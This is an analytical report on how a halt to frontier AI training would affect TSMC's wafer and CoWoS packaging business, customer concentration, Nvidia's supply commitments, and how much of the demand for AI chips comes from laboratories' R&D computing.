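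Networking chips also use CoWoS. Some high-end models carry HBM, and optical connections could bring more networking chips to CoWoS. TSMC's COUPE technology turns electrical signals into light close to the chip, which saves power when data moves between servers. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* describes TSMC as integrating COUPE into CoWoS. Wei said in July that production had started and that COUPE would become fairly important over the next few years. The buyers are mostly building AI data centres, and large training runs need especially fast networks, so a halt could reduce orders for networking chips and accelerators at the same time.

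Both replacements are smaller, so TSMC would have to sell more packages to process the same number of wafers. If a line switched from five-reticle accelerators to three-reticle server processors, TSMC would have to sell 21 processors for every 12 accelerators it lost.

TSMC could also convert some equipment to other kinds of packaging. Much of a CoWoS line does general work: printing and plating copper wiring, forming solder bumps, moulding, grinding and cutting. InFO (Integrated Fan-Out), the method TSMC uses for Apple's phone processors, needs many of the same steps, and CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L have more in common with it than CoWoS-S does. Some tools are harder to move:

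- Equipment that etches and fills through-silicon vias has no role in a package without silicon interposers or bridges.
- Machines set up to place and bond very large modules can handle smaller ones, but they would be expensive for the job.
- Stacking chips directly on top of one another, which TSMC calls SoIC, needs much cleaner and more precise bonding than solder bumps do, and so different bonding machines.
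- Testers are fairly general, but the sockets and handlers that hold each package are not.

Conversion would therefore save part of TSMC's investment, but TSMC would still need customers, and phones and PCs are unlikely to supply them. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, while a high-end phone reads less than a tenth of a terabyte a second from ordinary low-power memory mounted on or near the processor. The phone's processor is a single small chip with no second large processor to connect to, and a wide interposer would take up space in a device that must be thin and small. HBM would also make the phone much more expensive. Most PC processors are in a similar position, and those with several chips can usually use cheaper packaging methods.

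TSMC could therefore refill the wafer capacity freed by a cancelled accelerator order at quite a different rate from the packaging capacity. A phone-chip designer, for example, might take over the N3 wafers but not need the CoWoS capacity.

### Could TSMC take work back from other packagers?

TSMC doesn't package every accelerator it makes. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) also package them, and ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are among the largest. The CoWoS shortage has sent extra orders to Amkor and to UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, according to AsiaAI.FYI. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's packaging partners are expanding.

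Intel's EMIB is the main alternative design. It replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate only where neighbouring chips meet. The newer EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reported that some cloud companies were considering EMIB because their custom accelerators were outgrowing CoWoS. AsiaAI.FYI names Google and Amazon as target customers. More recently, TrendForce reported that EMIB-T yields had improved significantly and that TSMC was developing its own "EMIB-like" method.

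Wei welcomed the competition in July, saying EMIB-T would let customers package more chips and so buy more wafers from TSMC, whose wafer business is much larger than its packaging business. As long as packaging is the bottleneck, each accelerator Intel packages can add to TSMC's revenue.

In a downturn, TSMC's own lines would be partly empty and it would want back the work that had gone to other packagers, so those firms would absorb the first part of the fall. The more work they had at the start, the more this would protect TSMC. As an illustration, suppose that other firms have 28% of total capacity, TSMC has 72%, and every line is full before the halt. The 28% is DIGITIMES's forecast for "CoWoS-like" capacity in 2026, which is now dated.

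| Fall in total demand | TSMC lines in use if all packagers lose equally | TSMC lines in use if it takes back all it can |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 28% | 72% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 83% |
| 60% | 40% | 56% |

The last column is a best case for TSMC, and the real buffer would be smaller. Moving an accelerator designed for EMIB to a CoWoS line would require its designer to lay out the package again and repeat months of testing, which makes little sense for a product that may sell for only a year or two. Some work would also stay with EMIB because of contracts and because customers want to keep the second supplier they worked to find.

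Location also matters, because a customer that wanted its chips packaged in the United States would not want TSMC to bring the job back to Taiwan. TSMC planned two packaging plants in Arizona, and a partner was already building nearby, according to Roadshowing's summary of the October 2025 earnings call, *台积电 (TSM.US) 2025年第三季度业绩电话会*.

TSMC would find it easier to take back the CoWoS work it outsources than work that has gone to EMIB. The outsourced work is often the last stage, mounting finished modules on substrates, so taking it back would occupy TSMC's assembly staff and machines but wouldn't fill its interposer lines.

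TSMC has not said what it would do. In October, during a shortage when TSMC had no spare capacity, an analyst asked whether it would take on packages that a competitor failed to deliver. Wei did not answer directly, but said the first priority was to get customers' products to market.

Unmet demand probably protects TSMC better than the outside work does. Wei said the gap between demand and capacity was larger in packaging than in wafers, so the first cancellations after a halt would shorten the queue but leave the lines full. That protection shrinks as TSMC adds capacity. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month or more during 2027, a halt late in the year would leave TSMC with a shorter queue and many more machines to fill than a halt in January would.

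## Which customers place the orders, and how firmly are they committed?

TSMC had 534 customers in 2025, but two of them, which it calls customer A and customer B in its filings, accounted for 36% of its revenue. Customer A is very probably Nvidia and customer B Apple, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on a podcast in January 2026 that Nvidia had overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer.

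### How concentrated is TSMC's revenue?

The 2025 amounts below come from TSMC's accounts. The 2024 amounts follow from the reported growth rates.

| Customer | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (probably Nvidia) | about NT$353bn (12%) | NT$726.9bn (19%) | 106% |
| B (probably Apple) | about NT$624bn (22%) | NT$645.1bn (17%) | 3% |
| All others | about NT$1,917bn (66%) | NT$2,437bn (64%) | 27% |

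Nvidia accounted for about 41% of TSMC's revenue growth in 2025, and Apple for about 2%. At the year's average exchange rate, Nvidia paid about US$23.3 billion and Apple about US$20.7 billion.

The next tier also has few customers. TSMC's ten largest customers accounted for 68% of its revenue in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 76% in 2024, according to its 2024 annual report. The eight after Nvidia and Apple accounted for 42% in 2024, an average of about 5% each. If the next eight again accounted for 42% in 2025, the ten largest customers' share was about 78%.

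Apple has products made in at least a dozen TSMC factories, according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, while Nvidia buys a huge number of wafers at or near the leading edge. A fall in Nvidia's orders would therefore hit TSMC's newest and most expensive factories hardest.

Early in 2026, DIGITIMES forecast that Nvidia and Apple would together provide more than 40% of TSMC's revenue for the year, according to Asia Business Daily. If that revenue were US$176 billion, the two companies would account for at least US$70 billion. If Apple's spending stayed flat, Nvidia would have to pay about US$50 billion, or 28% of TSMC's revenue.

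Nvidia's growth gives a similar estimate. Nvidia reported revenue of US$115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. If its payments to TSMC also doubled in 2026, they would reach about US$47 billion, or 27% of TSMC's revenue. This is only a rough check, because Nvidia's revenue also reflects its own prices and the cost of memory.

### Why does Nvidia alone match the AI share?

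Nvidia accounted for 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, which is as large as the "high-teens" share that TSMC gave for all AI accelerators. Nvidia paid US$23.3 billion, while accelerators brought in about US$22 billion if "high-teens" means 18%. If Nvidia had bought only accelerators, nothing would be left for AMD, which also sells them, or for Google and Amazon, which have custom accelerators made at TSMC.

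Some of what Nvidia buys must therefore fall outside TSMC's definition of an accelerator. The amount depends on what share of accelerator revenue came from other customers, which TSMC has not disclosed. The table shows the amount under three assumptions about that share.

| Other customers' share of accelerator revenue | Nvidia's accelerators | Nvidia's other purchases | Other purchases as a share of Nvidia's total |
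|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | US$19.8bn | US$3.5bn | 15% |
| 20% | US$17.6bn | US$5.7bn | 24% |
| 30% | US$15.4bn | US$7.9bn | 34% |

Chips for gaming, PCs and cars explain part of the gap. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was US$194 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to the earnings call transcript in Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Its total revenue was US$215.9 billion, so about 10% came from other products. If Nvidia paid TSMC the same share of revenue on every product, these would account for about US$2.4 billion of Nvidia's payments to TSMC. The amount may be higher, since Nvidia probably earns less on a gaming chip than on an accelerator with the same area of silicon.

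Subtracting US$2.4 billion isn't enough by itself, because it leaves US$20.9 billion for Nvidia's data-centre chips and only about US$1.1 billion for every other company's accelerators. That is hard to believe, since Google and Amazon both run large numbers of their own accelerators.

Nvidia also sells server CPUs and networking chips for its data-centre systems. TSMC excludes server CPUs from its accelerator figure and very probably excludes networking chips too. Packaging could also explain part of the gap. TSMC earned US$12–13 billion from packaging and testing in 2025, and if 40% of that came from Nvidia, Nvidia paid about US$5 billion. Customer A's total presumably includes these charges, but the accelerator figure may not. The two percentages don't contradict each other, because any combination of the three explanations could account for the difference.

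The wider measure is more useful here because a halt would also reduce orders for the other chips in an AI data centre. If other customers account for 10–30% of accelerator revenue, adding their accelerators to Nvidia's US$20.9 billion of data-centre purchases gives US$23–27.5 billion, or 19–23% of TSMC's 2025 revenue. Accelerators as TSMC defines them account for 18%. The wider measure still leaves out AMD's server processors and Broadcom's networking chips.

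### Who gets the CoWoS capacity?

TSMC does not publish how it divides CoWoS capacity among customers. Nvidia is the largest AI buyer. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall, because of demand for processors that run AI agents.

Nvidia could use more wafers even if its share of capacity fell. If its share went from, say, 60% to 50% while TSMC's average capacity rose from 100,000 to 165,000 wafers a month, Nvidia's use would rise from 60,000 to 82,500. The forecast for AMD matters more in a halt, because if AMD's agent-related processors do take up a significant part of CoWoS capacity by 2027, TSMC will have packaging customers whose demand doesn't depend on training.

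Amazon has also recently sent more AI chip designs to TSMC, so its chip-design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, is getting more N3 wafers, as Chen reported in September. Google orders its accelerators, called TPUs, from TSMC through design partners, chiefly Broadcom and more recently MediaTek, so Broadcom's orders partly reflect Google's plans.

TSMC's total packaging revenue would fall if all its AI customers cut their orders together, but not if one of them took over capacity from another.

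### Who pays in the end?

Most of the companies that order accelerators from TSMC sell them to others. Wei said on the July call that TSMC's "customers' customers" were mainly cloud companies. The table lists the main sales routes.

| TSMC's customer | AI products | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs, server processors, networking chips | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, smaller AI clouds, governments |
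| Broadcom and MediaTek | Google's TPUs; Broadcom also designs for others | Google and AI laboratories that rent from it |
| Annapurna Labs | Amazon's Trainium accelerators | Amazon and AI laboratories that rent from it |
| AMD | GPUs, server processors | Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others |

Some companies create demand for several kinds of AI chip. Manufacturing Dive lists Amazon and Google among the buyers of Nvidia's GPUs, and both also develop their own accelerators. The laboratories overlap even more. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so if it needed less computing, Nvidia, Broadcom and Annapurna could all order fewer wafers from TSMC.

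Nvidia also finances some of its own customers. In fiscal 2026 it invested US$17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, and these companies include AI developers that buy its products directly or through cloud companies. By July 2026 it had committed another US$25 billion to future equity investments and US$29 billion to renting cloud services, according to its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026). Nvidia explains in the commentary that many AI clouds and model developers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support, so it is helping some of them secure land, power and data-centre space.

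In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked whether TSMC would finance its customers' customers, and Wei said that it had not done so. TSMC would therefore avoid direct losses on such investments if a halt ruined an AI laboratory. It could still lose orders, because a laboratory that could no longer raise money would stop renting computing power, and its cloud provider would need fewer new accelerators.

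### How much do separate customers help?

Having several customers protects a supplier when their orders don't all rise and fall together. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and AMD, so it keeps the business if AMD takes sales from Nvidia. But a rule that applied to every frontier developer would push all their orders in the same direction.

The difference is easy to calculate. Take *n* customers of equal size, whose orders each typically vary by σ (the standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. Their combined orders then vary by:

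σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

In an example with invented numbers, TSMC has five customers whose orders each typically vary by 30%. Total orders then vary by about 13% if the customers are independent (ρ = 0), 27% if their correlation is 0.8, and 30% if it is 1, the same as with a single customer. This is why adding a sixth AI company would do little to protect TSMC from a halt.

Orders from Apple, car makers and the many small customers on older nodes are much less exposed to a halt than those from AI companies, because people don't buy products like phones for frontier training. AI companies would also respond differently from one another, since some use more of their accelerators for training than others.

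Fontanelli also asked about customer concentration, because he thought TSMC's exposure to its five largest customers was becoming meaningfully larger than at any time in its history. "No, that's not our concern," TSMC's Wei replied. He said he was happy that customers were growing, and that there were many new players in the AI industry.

This is a reasonable answer if the worry is that Nvidia might lose its lead or switch to another foundry, but it doesn't address a shock to AI as a whole, because the new players are in the same industry. TSMC's annual report for 2024 is more cautious. The company warns that sales could vary significantly if customers' growth, particularly in AI, proves "volatile or not sustainable". It also lists changes in regulatory restrictions among the reasons a major customer might cut its purchases. Companies list many unlikely events in such warnings, and TSMC probably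 had export controls in mind, but a training halt would also be a regulatory restriction.

Wei has sounded less relaxed about building for AI demand. According to Culpium, he said in January 2026, "I am also very nervous," and added that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC.

### How soon would a cancellation reach TSMC's revenue?

Across the industry, a leading-edge wafer typically spends three to four months in the factory, then roughly one or two more in packaging and testing, though a complex new product can take longer. As a rough check, TSMC's inventory equaled 87 days of costs at the end of June and 82 days at the end of September (the September figure is from the call transcript in 张).

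If a wafer's cost builds up evenly during production, the average unfinished wafer carries half its final cost, and 82 days of inventory would correspond to a production time of about 164 days, or five and a half months. The real average production time is shorter because inventory also includes raw materials and finished goods. That average also covers older nodes, whose wafers need fewer steps.

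If a halt began on 1 January 2027 and accelerator customers immediately stopped ordering new wafers, TSMC would normally finish the wafers already in production and expect payment for them.

| Period | Likely effect on TSMC |
|---|---|
| January–March | TSMC delivers wafers that it started in the autumn, so wafer revenue hardly changes |
| April–May | The first missing wafers reduce revenue |
| May–July | Fewer processors reach the packaging lines, and packaging revenue falls |
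| July–September | The first full quarter with lower revenue from both |

This is the fastest plausible case, and it ignores other customers who might take the freed capacity. The first drop would appear around 10 May, when TSMC published its April revenue. The company's second-quarter forecast, given on the mid-April earnings call, could provide an earlier warning. A normal forecast in January would offer little reassurance.

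Packaging revenue could fall sooner than the table shows. A customer can take delivery of finished processors and store them unpackaged, in what the industry calls a die bank. This would be tempting in a halt, because packaging would use up scarce and expensive HBM on accelerators that might not sell.

These delays also mean that a short wait would have little effect on orders. A customer that ordered chips on the first day of a 90-day wait would normally receive them after the wait ended, so it would have no reason to cancel unless it expected the wait to be extended or repeated.

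### How firm are Nvidia's commitments?

Nvidia's supply commitments have grown nearly eightfold in a year. These are promises to buy components or pay for manufacturing capacity in the future.

| Date | Supply commitments | Nvidia's revenue in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | US$50.3bn | US$57.0bn |
| January 2026 | US$95.2bn | US$68.1bn |
| July 2026 | US$279bn | US$96.2bn |
| October 2026 | US$390bn | US$115.8bn |

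The first two amounts come from Fortune (2026), the third from Nvidia's July commentary, and the last from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at US$540 billion.

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, so the products it sold cost it about US$29 billion. At that rate, its US$390 billion of commitments to suppliers would cover more than three years of costs, whereas a year earlier its commitments covered less than one. Higher memory prices account for some of the increase, but Nvidia has also become much more committed to its suppliers.

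TSMC's share of these commitments is unknown and could be much smaller than the total suggests. In August Nvidia had US$160 billion of commitments for memory alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. If the July total of US$279 billion includes all of that, US$119 billion was left for TSMC and every other supplier, including packaging companies, server manufacturers and substrate makers. In November Nvidia announced agreements with two substrate makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, to support additional capacity.

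TSMC is probably owed much less than the whole US$119 billion. The whole amount would equal about two and a half years of Nvidia's payments to TSMC at the rate estimated for 2026.

The dates matter as much as the total. In July Nvidia expected its supply commitments to fall due as follows:

- August 2026 to January 2027: US$92 billion
- Fiscal 2028 (to January 2028): US$87 billion
- Fiscal 2029 (to January 2029): US$88 billion
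- Later: US$12 billion

The US$92 billion covers only about six months, so the annual rate of commitments falls by more than half when fiscal 2028 begins. The US$111 billion that Nvidia added by October has probably offset some of that drop. But a halt in early 2027 would come as the July commitments were declining.

A commitment is also weaker than a completed sale, because supply contracts can allow a buyer to cancel or postpone an order for a fee, especially before production starts. Nvidia could probably afford to honour its promises to TSMC at first, since its operating income was US$77.5 billion in the October quarter alone, but it might prefer to pay a penalty rather than take chips it couldn't sell. TSMC might agree to a delay to keep a customer it will need later. In July Wei gave a similar reason for TSMC's restraint on prices, saying that its customers had to succeed. A halt with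 chip limits would weaken the contracts further, because a government ban on production could release both sides from them.

Some customers also pay foundries in advance to reserve capacity. The foundry records the money as a liability and deducts it from later bills. A prepayment protects TSMC's cash more than its revenue, because TSMC still has to deliver wafers to record a normal sale. It also gives the customer a reason to postpone an order rather than cancel it. The terms of any prepayments by Nvidia to TSMC are not public.

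TSMC's own commitments are harder to escape than its customers'. Nvidia can stop ordering wafers much sooner than TSMC can stop paying for factory equipment, because once TSMC has bought the equipment, it bears the cost whether or not customers return.

### How much of the demand is real?

TSMC's unfilled orders may protect it less than they seem to, because some of them might never have become sales anyway. In July, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked Wei how TSMC plans its capacity. Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC makes its own judgement of what customers will need.

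Total orders can exceed demand even when every customer is honest. If three accelerator designers each expect to win 40% of the market, together they will order enough chips for 120% of it. The same demand can also be counted twice if a hyperscaler orders both Nvidia GPUs and its own custom accelerators for one data centre, intending to install whichever arrives first.

Shortages also give customers a reason to exaggerate their orders. A company that needs 100 wafers and expects to receive 80% of its order will ask for 125. No direct evidence shows how common this is among TSMC's customers, but the problem is familiar in the chip industry.

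Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said in July that analysts were assuming that demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". According to 郑, Wei said in October that the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their demand. The table shows how much smaller the gap would be if customers were exaggerating their demand by various amounts.

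| Orders overstate real need by | Real shortage if orders are 30% above supply | Real shortage if orders are 50% above supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 20% | 8% | 25% |
| 30% | 0% | 15% |

Suppose that orders are 30% above supply and a halt removes 10% of real demand. If customers have not exaggerated their orders, demand would still be 17% above supply and TSMC would keep running at full capacity. If they have overstated their needs by 20%, about 2% of its capacity would stand idle. Customers would also drop their exaggerated orders first, since they would no longer need to over-order to get enough chips, so the queue could shrink by much more than the lost training demand.

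Nvidia's forecast supports the view that the shortage is real. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expects demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but it has also backed the forecast with its own money. Wei was confident about demand through 2029 or 2030 but "not very sure" whether it would dip before then.

TSMC has begun checking for itself whether customers can use the chips they order. Wei said in July that the company was looking at the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. According to the transcript in 张, he said the results were good so far and the cloud companies were well prepared.

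These checks should catch the simplest kind of exaggeration, an order for chips with nowhere to go. They are less useful for predicting the effect of a halt, because a data centre can have power, racks and a paying tenant and still depend on training for much of its work. TSMC has limited means of telling a training cluster from one that serves users. It said in its annual report that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into how buyers use its chips (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). The company was explaining why it could not always prevent chips from reaching buyers under US sanctions, but the same limit applies here.

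## How much of the demand for AI chips comes from frontier training?

TSMC does not report how much of its accelerator revenue depends on training, so the evidence has to come from the users: what AI laboratories spend on computing, and how much of the world's supply they take. Two fractions give a rough estimate:

training share = laboratories' share of new accelerators × fraction of their computing used for research and development (R&D)

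Accounts published in 2026 give a fairly good idea of the R&D fraction at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the labs' share of new accelerators is much less certain.

### Four uses of an accelerator

A frontier laboratory uses its accelerators in four main ways:

- **Final training runs** produce the models that the laboratory releases.
- **Research experiments** test ideas, usually on a smaller scale. They include failed runs and models that the laboratory never releases.
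- **Inference for customers** answers paying and free users.
- **Inference for training** generates material for a model to learn from, as in reinforcement learning.

The three kinds of halt would affect these uses differently.

| Use | Short wait | Training-only halt | Halt with chip limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Research experiments | Continue, without the new model's help | Small ones continue | Small ones continue on existing chips |
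| Inference for customers | Continues | Continues | Continues, with few new chips |
| Inference for training | Continues, but not with the new model | Stops for frontier models | Stops for frontier models |

The short-wait column follows Amodei's plan.

Experiments are the hardest use to classify. Even under the MIRI draft's lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could run more than three million unrestricted experiments in a year, enough to keep its chips busy legally. But it might not want to pay for that many, since many experiments exist to prepare for a larger run. The laboratory would probably keep experimenting if it expected a short halt, but would cut back if it expected a permanent one.

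Company accounts combine final training runs, experiments and inference used in training under R&D. R&D computing is therefore the best available measure of training, but it is broad because it includes every experiment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on R&D

The best-known breakdown of computing spending is for OpenAI in 2024. The research group Epoch AI started from press reports of OpenAI's total computing expenses, which were about $7 billion, with $5 billion (71%) for R&D and $2 billion for inference, according to AIgazine. It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Those runs cost only about $480 million, or 7% of the computing budget, and most of that was for GPT-4.5.

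OpenAI's R&D expenses rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, TechSpot reported. The figures come from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and were verified by the Financial Times, according to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The R&D total overstates spending on computing because it also includes researchers' pay.

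OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, are a better guide. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending and $6.1 billion, or about 81%, of OpenAI's cost of revenue. R&D therefore made up 64% of the $16.7 billion total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a close figure, $16.3 billion, for OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing that year. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for things other than computing.

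Epoch AI's estimates imply a lower R&D share. It estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference and earned $6 billion between August and December 2025. At the same ratio, inference for the whole year would have cost about $8.7 billion, leaving 47% of the cloud spending for R&D. The accounts are better evidence because they record actual payments, and $10.59 billion of R&D payments to Microsoft is hard to reconcile with such a low share.

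Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI's spending doesn't include that computing. Epoch AI thinks it could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including that much would lower the R&D share from 64% to about 51%.

Epoch AI used The Information's reporting to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts R&D at 60% of the total. Epoch derived the inference figure indirectly, by assuming that a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue left $2.7 billion of costs, all of them for inference.

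Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and the filing discloses its costs. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A footnote in the filing breaks down costs by purpose. For every $100 of revenue, these were $14.60 for cost of revenue, about $60 for R&D and $23 for sales and marketing, as calculated in Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, Part 2* (2026).

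The footnote doesn't separate the computing within each category. Parekh explains that cost of revenue includes only the computing that serves paying customers, while sales and marketing includes the computing for free users and the fees that Anthropic pays its cloud partners. This is enough to set limits on R&D computing per $100 of revenue:

- All computing: 8.945 ÷ 16.286 = $54.90
- Computing for paying customers: at most $14.60
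- Left for R&D and free users: $40.30

R&D used 73% of the computing if free users cost nothing, and 32% if the whole $23 of sales and marketing went on computing for them. The 32% figure is far too low because cloud fees take up much of the $23. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, and Epoch AI infers that the cloud companies took 20–40% of those sales in 2025. At 20%, their fees come to $9.60 per $100 of revenue. The remaining $13.40 of sales and marketing has to cover sales staff and advertising as well as free users, so at least $26.90 was left for R&D computing, or 49% of the total. At 40%, the minimum is 66%. An R&D share near 60% seems most likely, about the same as in 2025.

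| Laboratory and period | R&D share of computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 71% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 64%, or about 51% with Microsoft's inference | Calculated from leaked accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 49–73% | Calculated from its filing |

It would be natural to expect R&D's share to collapse as customers arrive, but Anthropic's accounts don't show that. Its revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Cost of revenue rose only about 2.3-fold, because serving customers became much cheaper per dollar of sales. R&D expenses rose about 5.3-fold. (This includes pay, so R&D computing may have grown at a different rate.)

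The third quarter may have been different. Anthropic's computing expense rose 77% from the second quarter, to $9.863 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, while revenue rose 47%. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of this paid for capacity under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long-term contracts. If all the short-term capacity served customers, R&D took at most 49% of the quarter's computing expense. Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) complains that the filing omits how much text and other data Anthropic's models process for customers and how much of the contracted capacity is in use. Either figure would help show how the extra computing was used.

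Final training runs are a small part of R&D compute spending at every company where anyone has measured them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI repeated its OpenAI analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It compared each company's spending on R&D compute with the estimated training cost of the models the company released about a quarter later. A rule that stopped only final runs would directly affect a very small part of the demand for chips.

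### Who else uses AI chips?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, based on how many 8-bit calculations a chip can theoretically do per second. For OpenAI, it starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI's fleet has roughly the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew, and estimates that this much power could run 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25–2.19 million. Dividing OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices gives a similar estimate of 1.64 million.

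The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it is based on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about Anthropic's mix of chips, that is about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 7–10% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic together would then account for 17–25% of the total.

Much of the rest has little to do with frontier models. Google and Meta use accelerators to choose advertisements and recommend videos and posts. Epoch AI tries to exclude this work from its figures for the two companies' AI laboratories, but acknowledges that the separation is imprecise. Cloud companies also rent accelerators to banks, drug companies, universities and thousands of smaller AI developers.

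Recommendation systems are also trained, often daily on fresh data, but politicians proposing a frontier halt aren't worried about them. A training-only halt would probably exempt them, though a carelessly written limit based only on FLOP might still cover the largest ones.

The laboratories' share of new chips matters more for TSMC's future revenue than their share of existing ones. Their share of new chips is probably higher, because their capacity has been growing faster than everyone else's. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, and Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold.

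Suppose the five laboratories start with 40% of the world's AI computing and everyone else doubles their capacity within a year. The laboratories' share of the new capacity then depends on how fast they grow:

| Growth of the laboratories' capacity | Their share of new capacity |
|---|---|
| 2-fold, the same as everyone else | 40% |
| 2.5-fold | 50% |
| 3.8-fold | 65% |

Anthropic's contracts suggest that its spending on computing will grow rapidly. According to Sacra, it owes $69.8 billion under purchase commitments and leases in the 12 months from October 2026, compared with the $18.8 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. It has also agreed to $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, a TSMC customer. Strauss and O'Reilly write that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so TSMC's orders for 2027 partly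 reflect what laboratories expected in 2026.

In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers, but it did not give the amount. Epoch AI thinks the company is very likely OpenAI.

### Has inference already taken over?

Nvidia's executives often talked about inference in 2026. In March, CEO Jensen Huang said that "the inference inflection has arrived" and put demand through 2027 at $1 trillion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026). In May, CFO Colette Kress attributed record sales growth to an "inflection in inference demand" on Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

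Neither of these statements includes a percentage, but in February 2024 Kress estimated that inference had accounted for about 40% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over the previous year. She had to estimate because Nvidia mostly sells to companies that then decide how to use the chips. The hyperscalers don't publish the split between training and inference for their own fleets.

Huang and Kress could be right about the boom even though OpenAI and Anthropic spend most of their computing budgets on R&D. More than half of the world's AI computing is outside the five largest laboratories, and companies that don't develop frontier models use their accelerators mainly to run finished models or to train smaller ones. An inflection also refers to growth rather than to a share of the total. If inference rose from 40 units to 100 while training rose from 60 to 100, inference would supply 60% of the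 growth but make up only half of the total.

Chip designers also count much of the computing in reinforcement learning as inference, while laboratories count it as R&D. A training-only halt could stop this computing, so a large "inference" share in a chip company's reports would overstate the demand that is safe from a halt. Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of frontier training since 2024, so the overstatement has probably grown, but no laboratory has published how much of its R&D computing goes to this kind of inference.

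### Did TSMC build its CoWoS capacity for training?

If CoWoS were useful only for training, a halt would idle the packaging lines even if demand for inference grew rapidly. The early expansion of CoWoS capacity gives that premise some support. The shortage began in 2023, when laboratories and cloud companies were ordering H100s to build large training clusters, and in 2024 OpenAI still spent about 71% of its computing budget on R&D.

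But even if TSMC had built every line up to 2024 for training, those lines would make up only about a quarter of its capacity at the end of 2026, according to figures in the Taiwanese press. Wei has since added AI agents to his explanations of demand.

The timing alone can't settle the question, because labs have also used many of the newer chips for R&D. The chips' design is better evidence. Inference needs HBM, and therefore CoWoS, at least as much as training does.

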